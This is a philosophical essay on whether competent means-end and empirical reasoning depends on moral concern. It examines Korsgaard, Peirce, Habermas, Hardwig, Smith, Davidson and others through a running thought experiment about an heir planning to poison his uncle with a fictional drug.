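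In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard compares two versions of the instrumental principle. In the first, if you *have a reason* to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. In the second, if you *are going to* pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. She rejects the second version because it derives a reason from a mere fact about what someone will do. But the first version applies only to people who have reasons for their ends, and the instrumental principle cannot supply those reasons. She concludes that it is incoherent to think, as many people do, that practical reason requires only taking the means to our ends.

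### From a norm for ends to a moral norm

Even if the first five steps succeed, they show only that the heir needs some norm for his ends. Korsgaard's own wording reflects this. In a sentence quoted in *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a working paper from the University of Bochum, she writes that "hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones", but then adds two weaker alternatives. Perhaps hypothetical imperatives need only principles that direct us to certain ends, or only something that gives our ends some normative status.

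Prudence would satisfy the weakest version. The heir thinks a fortune will make him happy, and he regards his own happiness as a good reason to act. Korsgaard accepts that a principle of self-love could give people reasons for their ends, as long as those ends do not conflict with morality. But the heir disputes that a conflict with morality would rule out his ends, so she needs the last two steps to establish that it would.

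Kong reconstructs the sixth step as a regress. When the heir asks what makes his end worth pursuing, he finds that its value comes from his having chosen it. He must therefore be treating his own rational choice as a source of value, and so of laws. For the seventh step, Korsgaard relies on her argument against particularistic willing, which Pauer-Studer (2017) summarizes in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*. Particularistic willing would be acting on a reason that had no implications for any other case. Korsgaard thinks this is impossible, because nothing would then distinguish a person's choice from an impulse that happened to move him. She concludes that all willing is universal, and infers from this that whoever wills must will his maxim as a universal law.

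Someone can reason from a general principle without accepting a moral one. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (Wallace 2001) gives the example of a man who sees an action film because he is in the mood for one. He thereby accepts that, other things being equal, people have a reason to see the kind of film they are in the mood for. This principle is general but modest, and Wallace thinks the phrase "universal laws" is overblown for it. An heir's principle might likewise be to poison rich relatives whenever he can do it undetected. He can even agree that anyone in his position, including his own nephew, would have the same reason, and guard against being poisoned himself. None of this commits him to accepting that his principle must be one his victims could share.

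Wallace also rejects the fourth step. People sometimes choose to do things without believing they have good reason to. A teacher may cancel her class and go to the beach without believing that the pleasure justifies it, and an embittered man may do something precisely because it is bad. Such people can be very skillful, as Wallace notes many of us are at procrastinating. He calls this sort of skill "cleverness", borrowing Aristotle's word. If he is right, the heir could kill his uncle out of spite, admit that he has no good reason to, and still work out the dose correctly.

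Korsgaard also has a reply to people who accept the instrumental principle but distrust morality because it claims to bind us regardless of what we want. She points out that the instrumental principle does so too. "You ought to exercise" applies only to someone who wills to be healthy, but "take the means to the ends you will" applies to everyone. This is a good reply to that kind of distrust, but it does not show that any other principle binds us in this way, and a skeptic might respond by doubting the instrumental principle as well. *Against All Reason?* does this, arguing that an instrumental norm would have to be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also violate, and that no version, including Korsgaard's, meets both conditions.

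### Kong's reply

Kong thinks that Korsgaard derives the instrumental principle from the wrong concept. For Kant, the principle holds because the concept of willing an end contains the concept of willing the means. Korsgaard derives it from the concept of a rational agent instead. Kong objects that we could then derive the moral law in the same way, although Kant insisted that the moral law was synthetic and could not be extracted from a concept like this.

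On Kong's own account, we judge instrumental reasoning by whether the person understands the world correctly and whether his action would work. She finds theoretical thinking in two places. First, desires involve concepts. The heir cannot want a fortune without some idea of what a fortune is, and only experience can teach him which things give him pleasure. Second, he has to judge what is physically possible. He combines scattered observations into a rule, such as that 160 units of ombrine are always fatal, and changes his plan if the rule shows it would fail. Kong attributes any failure to adjust his plan to the circumstances to unawareness of his surroundings or a lack of relevant experience, neither of which is a moral failing.

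Kong therefore agrees that the heir applies a law to himself when he makes his plan, but says it is a law of nature. She adds that hypothetical imperatives have a weaker kind of necessity than moral ones, which is why Kant calls them rules and counsels and reserves "commands" for morality.

Kong has a moral motive for keeping the two kinds of reasoning apart. She thinks that if moral principles were already part of working out the means, they could no longer serve as an independent standard for forbidding our plans. Similarly, a hospital checking its ombrine records would not rely on the clerk who wrote them.

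Much of this is about what Kant thought, and Korsgaard says that Kant was wrong about hypothetical imperatives. Both cite the same footnote in *Religion*, about the calculating being that never suspects there is a moral law. Kong uses it to refute Korsgaard's interpretation, while Korsgaard uses it to show that Kant never drew the conclusion he should have drawn. Kong is more convincing about Kant, but her account of instrumental reason leaves something out. The heir at the card table is right about the dose, the wine and the time, so he meets every theoretical standard, yet something has gone wrong. Kong says that we respond to hypothetical imperatives because we naturally want to be happy. That explains why people usually follow them, but not what is wrong with a person who doesn't.

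### An "ought" that comes from consistency

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* explains how an "ought" can arise once someone has judged what the means are. Suppose a man is determined to lose 20 pounds. He then has to assume that there is some way to do it and that he can carry it out. He concludes that the only way is to stop eating chocolate. This is a theoretical judgment, and he may be wrong. But once he has made it, he must stop eating chocolate if he is to keep pursuing his end. If he had no desire for chocolate, he would simply stop. Because he still wants it, he experiences this necessity as a demand, which the paper calls a "technical ought". He can get rid of the demand by giving up chocolate or by deciding that he would rather stay as he is.

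This sequence contains no moral principle. The demand arises because nobody can consistently be determined to achieve an end and unwilling to do the only thing that would achieve it. The heir at the card table has the same inconsistency. Steigleder, in *Hypothetische Imperative als reflexive Urteile*, likewise defends Kant's view that hypothetical imperatives rest on an analytic connection.

The Bochum paper answers Korsgaard's fourth step by distinguishing two things she might mean by having a reason for an end. An objective reason refers to some standard or norm. A subjective reason is only the agent's actual preference for pursuing the end over not pursuing it. The heir may know that the murder is wrong, and even that it will probably ruin him, and still prefer to commit it. This preference is enough to produce the technical ought. When prudence or morality overrides this ought, the paper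 says, it is still correct but no longer pertinent.

Korsgaard could ask why the heir should care about being consistent. The paper can answer that he cannot coherently keep his end while ignoring the demand for consistency, and that this demand hardly needs more authority because it applies only while he has the end. But calling his preference a "reason" is misleading if it suggests that something now counts in favor of the poisoning, so it is safer to say that his intentions conflict.

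### The Mafioso's code

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso illustrates the difference between a norm for ends and a moral norm. It appears in his commentary on the lectures published in Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). The Mafioso does not believe in relieving suffering because it is suffering, or in keeping promises because they are promises. He lives by a code of strength and honor, and when it requires him to do something hideous that he would like to run away from, he steels himself and does it.

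Suppose a man's boss orders him to burn down the shop of a baker he likes. He doesn't want to, but he thinks his code requires it. The code sets ends for him, it applies even when his inclinations oppose it, and he could violate it by losing his nerve. So he satisfies the first five steps of Korsgaard's argument without accepting any moral norm.

Korsgaard replied to Cohen that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up his way of life. He would discover this obligation if he kept asking why it matters to be strong and honorable. He would eventually find that he values his own humanity, which would commit him to valuing everyone else's. *Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard along these lines, attributing immoral actions to inadequate reflection. *The Mafioso Case* (2009) argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical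 reflection requires relating to other people as equals.

The Mafioso's reflections may not have to end where Korsgaard thinks. He might conclude that a man without honor is worth nothing, and so value himself for being honorable rather than for being human. We could insist that he hasn't reflected properly until he regards the baker as his equal, but then we would be building morality into the standard of good reflection.

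Korsgaard also holds that we experience an obligation when breaking it would threaten our sense of who we are. In a passage quoted by Downing, Cohen calls this a huge exaggeration. He says he would still be himself if he gave nothing to the distant dying people who trouble his conscience, though he wouldn't feel very good about it.

The Mafioso is a better test of Korsgaard's argument than of the dependence claim, because his loyalty to the code looks much like a conscience. One could say that he has moral motivation but the wrong moral principles.

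### An ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard, writing about Korsgaard's lectures in 1999, imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who has nothing like a conscience and whose one aim is to maximize the suffering of other people. Unlike the Roman emperor, he has no false beliefs, never contradicts himself and always takes the best means to his aim. Sharon Street later took up the example.

For example, Caligula might want to starve as many people as possible but have enough soldiers to blockade only one of two towns. A blockade would have a 50 percent chance of starving the first town's 1,000 inhabitants and a 90 percent chance of starving the second town's 400. He expects 500 deaths in the first town and 360 in the second, so he chooses the first. An official who wanted to save as many people as possible, but had enough spare grain to protect only one town, would do the same calculation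 and send the grain to the first town.

Korsgaard would say that Caligula contradicts himself, because he treats his own choice as enough to make an end worth pursuing but gives no weight to what his victims choose. In *The Sources of Normativity* she argues that reasons are public, somewhat as the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count only for himself. Caligula can reply that he understands his victims' reasons, and that he takes away the townspeople's bread because they have reason to want it. He can recognize their reasons without treating them as reasons for him, so Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that he must.

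Gibbard and Street both think that Caligula is coherent, but they disagree about whether he would have reason to torture people. Street concludes that he would, and adds that anyone so single-minded would be very unlike a human tyrant. Gibbard thinks we can grant that Caligula is consistent and still judge that he has no such reason. They can still agree about his forecast of the famine.

### Why care about being an agent?

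Korsgaard is a constitutivist, like Michael Smith. According to Pauer-Studer, she explains the view with the example of a house, which needs walls and a roof because its purpose is to give shelter. Anyone who builds a house must accept these standards, and in the same way, anyone who acts must accept the standards of action. On this view, the hypothetical imperative makes the agent a cause, since he has to be effective to bring anything about, and the categorical imperative makes him the cause, rather than some impulse within him.

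In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. Suppose Korsgaard proves that a person who ignores the categorical imperative isn't really an agent. The heir could answer that he is happy to be a "shmagent", Enoch's word for something very like an agent but without whatever is constitutive of agency. Strictly speaking, a shmagent doesn't perform actions, but the heir could still cause his uncle's death. If he needs a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, that reason can't come from the standards of agency.

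Constitutivists usually reply that agency is not optional. A builder can give up building houses, but a person who decides to give up agency acts as an agent in making that decision. Luca Ferrero adds that even asking for a reason to be an agent is an exercise of agency. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give us a reason to play it well, since someone forced to play chess may not care whether he wins.

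The constitutivist reply works if agency means only being the kind of creature that makes choices, since the heir cannot ask what to do without being one. But Caligula and the Mafioso make choices too. If agency also includes respect for humanity, it is no longer obvious that agency is inescapable, since these two seem to have escaped it. Constitutivists therefore need to show that the agency we cannot escape includes morality.

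### How constitutivists account for bad action

If the categorical imperative is part of what it is to act, it is hard to see how anyone could act wickedly. The same difficulty already arises for the instrumental principle. In a passage Kong quotes, Korsgaard says that someone who does not follow this principle is not willing the end at all. The heir at the card table would then not have violated the principle, because he would have stopped willing his uncle's death. Yet Korsgaard had insisted against Hume that it must be possible to violate a norm.

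Korsgaard answers that willing can succeed or fail by degrees, so a person can try to will something and do it badly. She compares bad actions to shabby houses and good actions to sound ones. According to Pauer-Studer, Korsgaard thinks that good actions unify a person and that bad ones fail to make him the single author of what he does. Korsgaard also borrows from Plato's *Republic*, where a bad constitution can govern a soul as well as a city. One person is ruled by honor, another by prudence, another by whatever he happens to want, and the tyrant by an obsession.

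Pauer-Studer objects that wicked people often plan with great care and may be as unified as anyone. Caligula is an extreme case, since everything he does serves a single aim. She also finds a conflict in Korsgaard's account, much like the one Sidgwick found in Kant's. If the will can adopt the wrong law and still be autonomous, then autonomy alone does not commit anyone to morality.

Pauer-Studer treats the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality rather than of agency in general. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but one who keeps doing it has stopped playing chess. Similarly, someone who lies now and then has broken a moral rule, while someone who rejects the whole practice risks losing his identity as a moral agent. This explains bad action better than Korsgaard's account does, but it gives up the claim that agency itself requires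 moral commitment. Someone who has left the practice of morality can still do many other things well.

### What the instrumental principle asks of a poisoner

Philosophers who accept the instrumental principle still disagree about what it requires of someone with a wicked end. On one reading, which John Broome has done most to develop, he must either take what he believes to be the necessary means or give up the end, and doing either satisfies the principle. On the other, only permissible ends create a requirement to take the means. Korsgaard adopts the second reading in *How We Can Be Free*, where she says that both the end and the means must at least be permissible.

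| What the heir does on Friday | "Take the means or drop the end" | "Only permissible ends bind" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his plan and pours 160 units | He complies | Nothing required him to pour |
| Keeps his plan but goes on playing cards | He violates the principle | He violates no instrumental requirement |
| Gives up his plan | He complies | No instrumental requirement applies |
| Keeps his plan and pours 10 units, thinking them fatal | He complies, but has a false belief | Nothing required him to pour, and he has a false belief |

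Neither reading implies that reason demands a murder, so the second has no advantage there. On the first, the heir, like Worsnip's assassin, can comply by giving up the murder. The second has difficulty with the heir who goes on playing cards. He is in the same muddle as a physician who plays cards when she means to bring a patient his medicine, and it would be odd to fault her intentions but not his. In Worsnip's terms, the first reading may concern structural irrationality and the second substantive irrationality.

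On both readings, the heir who pours 10 units has made a mistake about ombrine, and we can recognize it without deciding whether his end is permissible. This holds even if Korsgaard's whole argument succeeds. She would have shown that the heir has no right to treat his uncle's death as an end, and perhaps that he is not fully the author of what he does. That would be a fault in his willing, but his belief that 160 units are fatal would still rest on the same hospital records.

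A defender of the dependence claim might reply that competence includes choosing effective means, and that a person with a defective will does not fully choose anything. But the defect Korsgaard describes would not make the means less effective.

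## Does finding out the truth depend on concern for other people?

Korsgaard argued from what it takes to pursue an end. Other philosophers have argued from inquiry itself that nobody can follow probabilities, defend a claim or protect their own ability to learn without caring about other people, or at least accepting norms about how to treat them. If one of these arguments works, the heir already goes wrong in the hospital archive, while he is working out the dose.

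### Peirce's two packs of cards

In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Peirce imagined a man who has to draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other has 25 black and 1 red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal suffering. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack, but he found it hard to explain why.

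The difficulty comes from Peirce's view of probability. He thought that to call an inference probable is to say how often inferences of that kind lead to the truth. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The probability of drawing red from the first pack is 25/26 because about 25 in every 26 such draws come up red in the long run.
2. A single draw is simply red or black, so the frequency is not a fact about this man's draw.
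3. He will never draw again, so later draws cannot make up for a bad one.
4. Every life contains a limited number of risks, so the same difficulty affects all of a person's inferences taken together.
5. So someone who cares only about his own fate has no reason to follow probabilities.
6. But it is clearly reasonable to choose the mostly red pack.
7. So what makes it reasonable is an interest in how this way of choosing turns out for an unlimited community.

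Suppose 2,600 people face the same choice. If they all choose the mostly red pack, about 2,500 of them will be happy, and if they all choose the other pack, only about 100 will. Anyone who cares about all 2,600 therefore has a reason to want them to choose the mostly red pack. Peirce thought that the man with a single draw has a reason to choose it only if he shares this concern.

Peirce concluded that people must be unselfish to be logical. He said that logic requires three sentiments, which he compared to charity, faith and hope: an interest in an indefinite community, a recognition that this interest could become supreme, and a hope that intellectual activity will continue forever.

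This would be a strong form of the dependence claim, because almost all empirical reasoning relies on probabilities. In the hospital table, 95 of every 100 patients given 80 units of ombrine died. But the heir will give the drug only once, to one uncle. If Peirce is right, this rate gives him no reason to rely on 80 units unless his interests extend far beyond his own inheritance.

Peirce thought a person could be logical without being capable of sacrificing himself for the community. He thought it was enough to recognize that someone could make that sacrifice, and to regard one's own inferences as valid only so far as such a hero would accept them. The heir can meet that condition by asking which dose a hero would expect to be fatal. So even on Peirce's account, a logical person may need only to know what an unselfish person would infer, without being unselfish himself.

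### Choosing once, and only for oneself

In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Hilary Putnam agreed that a long run of draws cannot explain why someone in the card case who draws only once should choose the red pack. But he did not believe that a person facing eternal woe would choose it out of concern for others. He concluded that we have a basic, non-moral obligation to be reasonable that does not derive from anyone's welfare. On his view, there is no deeper answer to the question "why should I be reasonable?", which is the subtitle of Sleeper's *Peirce's puzzle and Putnam's progress* (1994).

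An egoist can say more than this if probabilities can also be degrees of confidence. The man knows that 25 of the 26 cards in the first pack are red, and he has no reason to expect any one card more than another. He should therefore be about 96 percent confident of drawing red from the first pack and about 4 percent confident of drawing it from the second. He wants to be happy, so he chooses the pack he thinks is more likely to make him happy, without considering anyone else's fate.

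He does not even have to say how much eternal happiness is worth, because both packs offer the same two outcomes and he only has to prefer the better chance of the better one. This matters because if the value of eternal happiness is infinite, a 4 percent chance of it seems to be worth as much as a 96 percent chance.

Peirce could ask why a better chance should matter to someone who draws only once, but the same question arises for a community. A thousand people could all choose the mostly red pack and all draw black cards. We dismiss this possibility because it is so improbable, even though those thousand draws will also happen only once. If we can reasonably rely on probability for a thousand draws, we should be able to rely on it for one.

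Peirce tried to avoid this problem by making the community unlimited. He admitted that we have no evidence that the human race will last forever, so he included hope among the requirements of logic. But hoping for an endless series of draws doesn't produce one, and even an endless series with the right frequency of red cards could begin with a thousand black ones.

Peirce's argument also classifies people oddly. A mother who cares only about her sick child, and has one chance to choose between two medicines, has interests as limited as the heir's. If he has no reason to follow the hospital's figures, neither does she. Caligula has unlimited interests, because he wants everyone who ever lives to suffer. He would advise all 2,600 people to choose the mostly black pack, and about 2,500 of them would be miserable. His advice relies on the same frequencies as Peirce's. So step 7, if true, would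 require interests that extend to an unlimited community, but not good will toward it.

The egoist's choice makes sense without any such interests, so the heir needs neither. If one crate of unlabeled bottles holds 25 bottles of ombrine and 1 of sugar water, and another holds the reverse, he should take his bottle from the first, even if he never intends to poison anyone else.

### What people accept when they argue

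The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel took over Peirce's idea of a community of inquirers but did not rest his case on probability. In an essay of 1973 on the foundations of ethics, he argued that anyone who argues has already accepted certain moral norms. Jürgen Habermas developed a similar argument in "Discourse Ethics" (1983). Leaving aside their differences for the moment, it has these steps:

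1. To claim that something is true is to claim that one could defend it against anyone's objections.
2. So people who argue seriously have to say what they believe, let everyone raise objections, and try to win agreement by reasons, not threats.
3. Someone who argues against these rules relies on them in doing so. Apel and Habermas call this a performative contradiction, because what the person says conflicts with what he must assume in order to say it.
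4. A person thinking alone raises objections and answers them, so the same rules apply to solitary thought.
5. So everyone who reasons has accepted norms of truthfulness and equal standing.
6. These norms are basic to morality.

This is partly right. Suppose a hospital board announces that it has shown ombrine to be safe, but it expelled every doctor who reported a death. We would say the board had shown nothing. If the heir ignores what the cook says about ombrine's bitter taste because she is only a cook, he may fail as a result. An objection can be correct whoever raises it, so a good inquirer can't dismiss people because of their rank.

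But a person can follow these rules while inquiring and break them elsewhere. The heir may discuss fatal doses with toxicologists every afternoon, report his results honestly and thank the youngest student for correcting him. When he hands his uncle the poisoned wine that evening, he is no longer arguing with anyone. Habermas himself, disagreeing with Apel, conceded that rules we cannot avoid in argument do not obviously govern what we do outside it.

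Habermas tried to close this gap by adding a premise about what it means to justify a norm. He thought that this premise and the rules of argument together imply that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of people generally following it. That may follow for someone who wants to justify a norm to others. But the heir is asking a factual question, whether 160 units are fatal, and he doesn't plan to justify the poisoning to anyone.

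The first four steps are also weaker than they look. Inquiry and argument are different activities, and someone can inquire successfully by deceiving people. The heir might pretend to be a physician to get a pharmacist to tell him how ombrine reacts with wine. He would violate the norm of truthfulness toward the pharmacist, but her answer would be just as good evidence as if he had asked honestly. Habermas would say the heir was acting strategically, not arguing with her. That seems correct, but it means a person can acquire knowledge without entering the kind of argument that has these norms.

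When he thinks alone, the heir has to avoid lying to himself and take his own doubts seriously, but neither requires him to be truthful to his uncle. O'Neill's proposal that reasoners rely only on principles others could adopt has much the same problem.

Habermas had a further reply to people who refuse to argue. He thought that they still live among others and became who they are by communicating with them. In his view, someone who only ever manipulated people would eventually have to choose between mental illness and suicide. This is a psychological claim, and Habermas offered little evidence for it. Even if it is true, it applies only to someone who deals honestly with no one, but the heir may have close friends and poison only one relative.

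Accepting the norms also wouldn't make the heir likely to follow them. Habermas came to stress that seeing good reasons for a norm gives people only a weak motive to obey it, and that upbringing and law have to supply the rest. If so, even an heir who had come to accept the moral norms through argument might lack the standing disposition that the dependence claim says he needs. The argument establishes only that he can't be a good inquirer if he refuses to hear objections to his beliefs about ombrine.

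### Who has to be honest?

Apel and Habermas describe rules that each participant must accept. The American philosopher John Hardwig instead asked what a whole community needs to know things. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), he discussed a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. None of them could have done, or even checked, all of the work, so each relied on the others for most of what the report said.

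In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argued that much scientific knowledge depends on the moral character of scientists, because they rely on each other's work. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurement without repeating it has to assume that the colleague is competent and careful, is telling the truth, and knows the limits of his own competence, and several of these are traits of character.

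Fear of exposure might be enough to keep people honest. Suppose the firm that makes ombrine offers a hospital clerk 30 coins to record some deaths as recoveries, and she would lose a post worth 400 coins to her if caught. If inspectors recount one table in ten, her expected loss is 40 coins, so she refuses the bribe even if she has no conscience. If they recount only one in twenty, her expected loss falls to 20 coins and she accepts. Michael Blais similarly suggested in 1987 that researchers could have selfish reasons to cooperate, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish those who cheat.

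Hardwig replied that fraud in science is often too hard to detect for this to work. Reviewers usually see only what the author chose to report, and repeating a long experiment may cost more than anyone will pay. Inspectors can take bribes, so someone has to check them too. He is probably right that without any conscientious people, science would be slower and researchers would have to give up some questions. They might still learn a lot where checking is quick and easy, as when a poison works on rats within an hour. And some scientists may be careful out of pride or love of the subject, which are not moral motives.

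Even if Hardwig is entirely right that no community can learn much about drugs unless most of its members are honest on principle, it doesn't follow that every member must be. A town can't survive without people who grow food, but a banker can eat well without growing any. Similarly, the heir needs the clerks to have counted the deaths honestly, and he needs good grounds for thinking that they did. If both conditions hold, he knows that 160 units are fatal, just as the physician who trusts the same table does.

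Hardwig's argument therefore shows that the heir probably could not have learned the dose so easily in a world full of people like him. This supports only the social version of the dependence claim, which is about what communities need.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith starts from a description of agents that is close to the definition of competence in empirical reasoning. In his view, an ideal agent fully has and exercises two capacities, to know the world he lives in and to realize his desires in it. If such an agent would have to care about other people, the ideal reading of the dependence claim may be true. Smith gave the argument in several papers, including *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), and it can be set out as follows:

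1. Some kinds of thing have a standard of success built in. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals without getting caught. Agents are such a kind.
2. An ideal agent exercises both of his capacities in a wide range of circumstances, including some in which he has very different desires.
3. In some of these circumstances the two capacities conflict. If he wants to believe something whether or not it is true, he can realize this desire only by ignoring the evidence.
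4. An overriding desire not to interfere with his own capacity to know would remove the conflict, so an ideal agent has that desire.
5. He must also be such as to remain ideal later, so he wants to preserve this capacity in the future, and the same goes for his capacity to realize his desires.
6. It would be arbitrary for these desires to concern only himself. So he also wants not to interfere with anyone else's capacities, and to do what he can to make sure that others have them.

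The conflict in step 3 is familiar. Suppose the cook sees the heir with the bottle. The heir badly wants to believe that she thought nothing of it, but if he believes it for that reason, she may send for the constable before he can carry out his plan. Anyone who wants to find out the truth has to keep their wishes from deciding what they believe.

Step 4 adds that an ideal agent does this by having a certain desire. Smith says he can think of nothing else that would unify an agent's mind equally well. But the heir might be a man whose wishes don't affect his beliefs, or who habitually checks whatever he would most like to be true. A follower of Hume could also say that we should rate people separately on how much they know and how well they get what they want, and accept that someone can do well on one and badly on the other. Smith replies that an account on which the ideal mind is more unified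 is better. That may be reasonable for an account of agents, but for empirical reasoning it seems enough that wishful thinking doesn't occur.

Even with the desire, the heir is committed only to his own knowledge, and he need not go further. In *A Reason to Know*, Leffler (2023) argues that even if all reasons depend on desires, everyone has a reason to know their surroundings, because everyone has a desire that supplies one. His argument draws on the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte's thoughts about security from powerful and unpredictable forces of nature. A poisoner could gladly accept such a reason, because it doesn't require concern for other people.

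All the moral content of Smith's argument enters at step 6, which Smith uses to explain why it is wrong to break promises. A young man tells a friend that he will meet her at the movies, then stays home because he doesn't feel like going. He has interfered with her knowledge by leading her to believe something false, and with her desires because she could have spent the evening on something that had a chance of success. By this standard the heir does far worse, because he deceives his uncle about the wine and then kills him, which prevents him from ever knowing or wanting anything again.

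### From a future self to other people

Smith supports step 6 mainly by comparing an agent's relation to his future self with his relation to other people. An agent can directly control what he believes and wants now by exercising his rational capacities. He can only influence what he will believe next year, for instance by taking notes or staying sober, and he can influence other people's beliefs in similar ways. Smith infers that since an ideal agent must look after his own later capacities, he must look after other people's too.

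*A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (Bukoski 2016) objects to this extension. As Lindeman reports the objection in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Smith assumes that our relationship to other people is not relevantly different from our relationship to our future selves. But my future self, unlike other people, will be me, or at least will be psychologically continuous with me. Smith needs to explain why such differences don't matter. Otherwise, Bukoski argues, the assumption is either unmotivated or already relies on the moral impartiality that Smith wants to derive.

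This objection is strong, as the heir's case shows. He takes care of his eyesight because he expects to use it next year to read his bank statements. He will never see anything with his uncle's eyes, so it isn't arbitrary for him, if he wants to go on knowing things, to distinguish between his own eyesight and his uncle's.

Bukoski also objects to step 5. A good missile destroys itself in hitting its target, so something can be ideal of its kind without being made to last. Lindeman replies that a missile does have to last until it has done its job, and that an agent's job is never done. People don't care for their families or try to stay healthy in order to finish doing so. If so, an agent always needs his capacities. This is a fair answer, and it explains why an heir who expects to live for decades should not ruin his memory with drink.

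For step 6, Lindeman thinks Smith has a better argument than the comparison. We depend on each other, so I can damage my own future capacities indirectly by harming someone I will later rely on. The heir might go blind and need his uncle to read to him. He is very unlikely to need any particular person, but Lindeman says that an ideal agent must have whatever she could possibly need to remain ideal, as far as this is under her control, and anyone might turn out to be the person she needs. Since she can't foresee who it will be, she has to want to help everyone, not only the people who will be useful to her.

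The uncle might read to the heir in his old age, but he might also discover the heir's debts and have him locked up without books for twenty years. If an ideal agent had to guard against every possible loss of her capacities, she would have as much reason to disable everyone who might attack her as to help everyone who might assist her. Lindeman mentions in a note that helping people may enable them to hinder us later, and suggests that Smith's qualification "insofar as possible" might be meant to cover this. But the qualification does not settle which of the two risks should count for more. A sensible heir would estimate both, and his estimates might not favor helping his uncle.

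Lindeman's argument would also give the heir an odd sort of concern for others, since he would want his uncle's mind to remain sound as a backup for his own. Smith says that an ideal agent wants to help others for its own sake, and someone who has this desire may be safer than someone who keeps calculating. But that would only show that the desire is useful, not that someone who lacks it is mistaken about anything. Lindeman's defense of Smith is also limited, since she says she isn't convinced that his project ultimately succeeds.

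Bukoski also objects that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. Just as a burglar may be excellent by the standards of burglary, an agent may be excellent by the standards of agency without being fully rational. But on Smith's account, a person's reasons depend on what a fully rational version of him would want him to do. Lindeman answers that excellence as an agent and full rationality go together, because someone without the desires that protect his capacities could be right about what is desirable only by luck. In *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, Enoch asks Smith why we should care about the function of agency at all, the same challenge he had earlier put to Korsgaard's constitutivism.

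The dependence claim could survive that challenge, because it is not about why we should care. Smith would need to show only that an ideal reasoner would have these desires, even if the heir were indifferent to that fact. But the argument has not shown that a reasoner would have them. Without step 6, we can describe an heir whose wishes never distort his beliefs, who keeps his mind in good order for the rest of his life, and who wants his uncle dead.

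### A world of ideal agents

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, defends the same desires in a new way. He now compares whole theories of what people have reason to do by asking how securely an ideal agent would do what that agent has most reason to do according to each theory. The more securely the agent would do this, the better the theory, provided that it doesn't assume more than its rivals.

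On a theory like Hume's, an ideal agent may sabotage his own future plans, because what he wants now may conflict with what he will want later. Other people may also thwart him. To rule this out, a follower of Hume has to stipulate that their desires happen to fit with his, that he is powerful enough to dominate them, or that they can't reach him. Otherwise, he may be unable to do what he has most reason to do.

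On Smith's alternative theory, anyone who lacks the desires to help and not to interfere is open to rational criticism, and an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents. Suppose a neighbor loses his desire not to interfere. He still has self-control, which Smith thinks might be as simple as a tendency to pinch oneself, where the pain restores the right desire. The neighbor recognizes that he has most reason not to interfere, exercises self-control, and leaves the ideal agent alone. Smith concludes that the ideal agent is more secure on this theory than on Hume's.

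The heir would be delighted to live among such neighbors. They would tell him the truth, teach him whatever he wanted to know about drugs, and never steal his notes. This security would come entirely from their desires. If he alone lacked those desires, his neighbors would be less secure, but he would be no worse at predicting what ombrine does. He would therefore benefit if everyone else accepted Smith's theory, and he could still plan by Hume's.

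Smith might answer that he is asking which theory gives the best account of an ideal agent, and that on his account, a world with the heir in it is not one in which everybody is ideal. But then the benefit of the theory belongs to the group of agents as a whole, as the benefit of honest clerks belongs to a hospital. We would still need a reason to count the heir's indifference to his neighbors as a defect in *his* capacity to know the world or get what he wants. Smith acknowledges that he has shown only that his account is better than the version of Hume's view he discusses, not that it is the best one.

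In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith suggested that ideal reasoners would end up with the same basic desires because the same moral arguments would persuade them. He now calls this attempt a failure. Two excellent philosophers could each make their beliefs and desires coherent, study and reject the other's premises, and still reach different moral views. Smith could not have said which of them had started from the right premises without already knowing what is worth wanting. The heir and an honest toxicologist could disagree about that indefinitely, although a few trials on rats would settle any disagreement about the dose.

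## Does understanding other people require sharing their moral concerns?

The heir can learn from a few trials on rats that 160 units of ombrine are fatal, but not that his uncle will drink them. To predict that, he has to understand his uncle, who trusts his family, and the cook, who has served his uncle for twenty years. Moral motives affect what both of them do.

Such motives can even reverse the effect of an incentive. Suppose the heir offers the cook 50 coins to spend Friday evening at her sister's. She is honest, and 50 coins for an evening off looks like a bribe, so she stays and watches him. If he had offered 2 coins for the coach fare, she would have gone. Someone who ignored her honesty and assumed she cared only about money would wrongly expect the larger offer to make her more likely to go.

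A defender of the dependence claim can therefore concede that reasoning about doses doesn't require moral motivation, and make only the narrower claim that someone without it cannot reason competently about other people. Donald Davidson, John McDowell and Iris Murdoch each gave an argument that seems to support the narrower claim, though none of them was defending the dependence claim.

### Davidson on making sense of someone

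Davidson, an American philosopher, asked how we could come to understand a person if we started out knowing nothing about what he means, believes or wants. This is difficult because we need to know some of these things to work out the others. In an essay in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson describes a climber who wants to see into the next valley and can choose an easy mountain that may not give him the view or a harder one that certainly will. We can infer from his choice how likely he thinks the view from the easy mountain is, but only if we know how he ranks the possible outcomes.

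The heir has the same problem at dinner, when he wants to know whether his uncle suspects him. Suppose a pleasant evening over his nephew's wine is worth 10 to the uncle, and being poisoned is worth −990. If pouring his own glass would make the evening only slightly less pleasant, worth 9, he will accept his nephew's glass only if he thinks the chance of poison is below 1 in 1,000. If he dreads a scene so much that refusing would be worth −90, he will accept at any chance below 1 in 10. So an uncle who drinks may trust his nephew almost completely, or he may suspect him and drink to avoid a scene.

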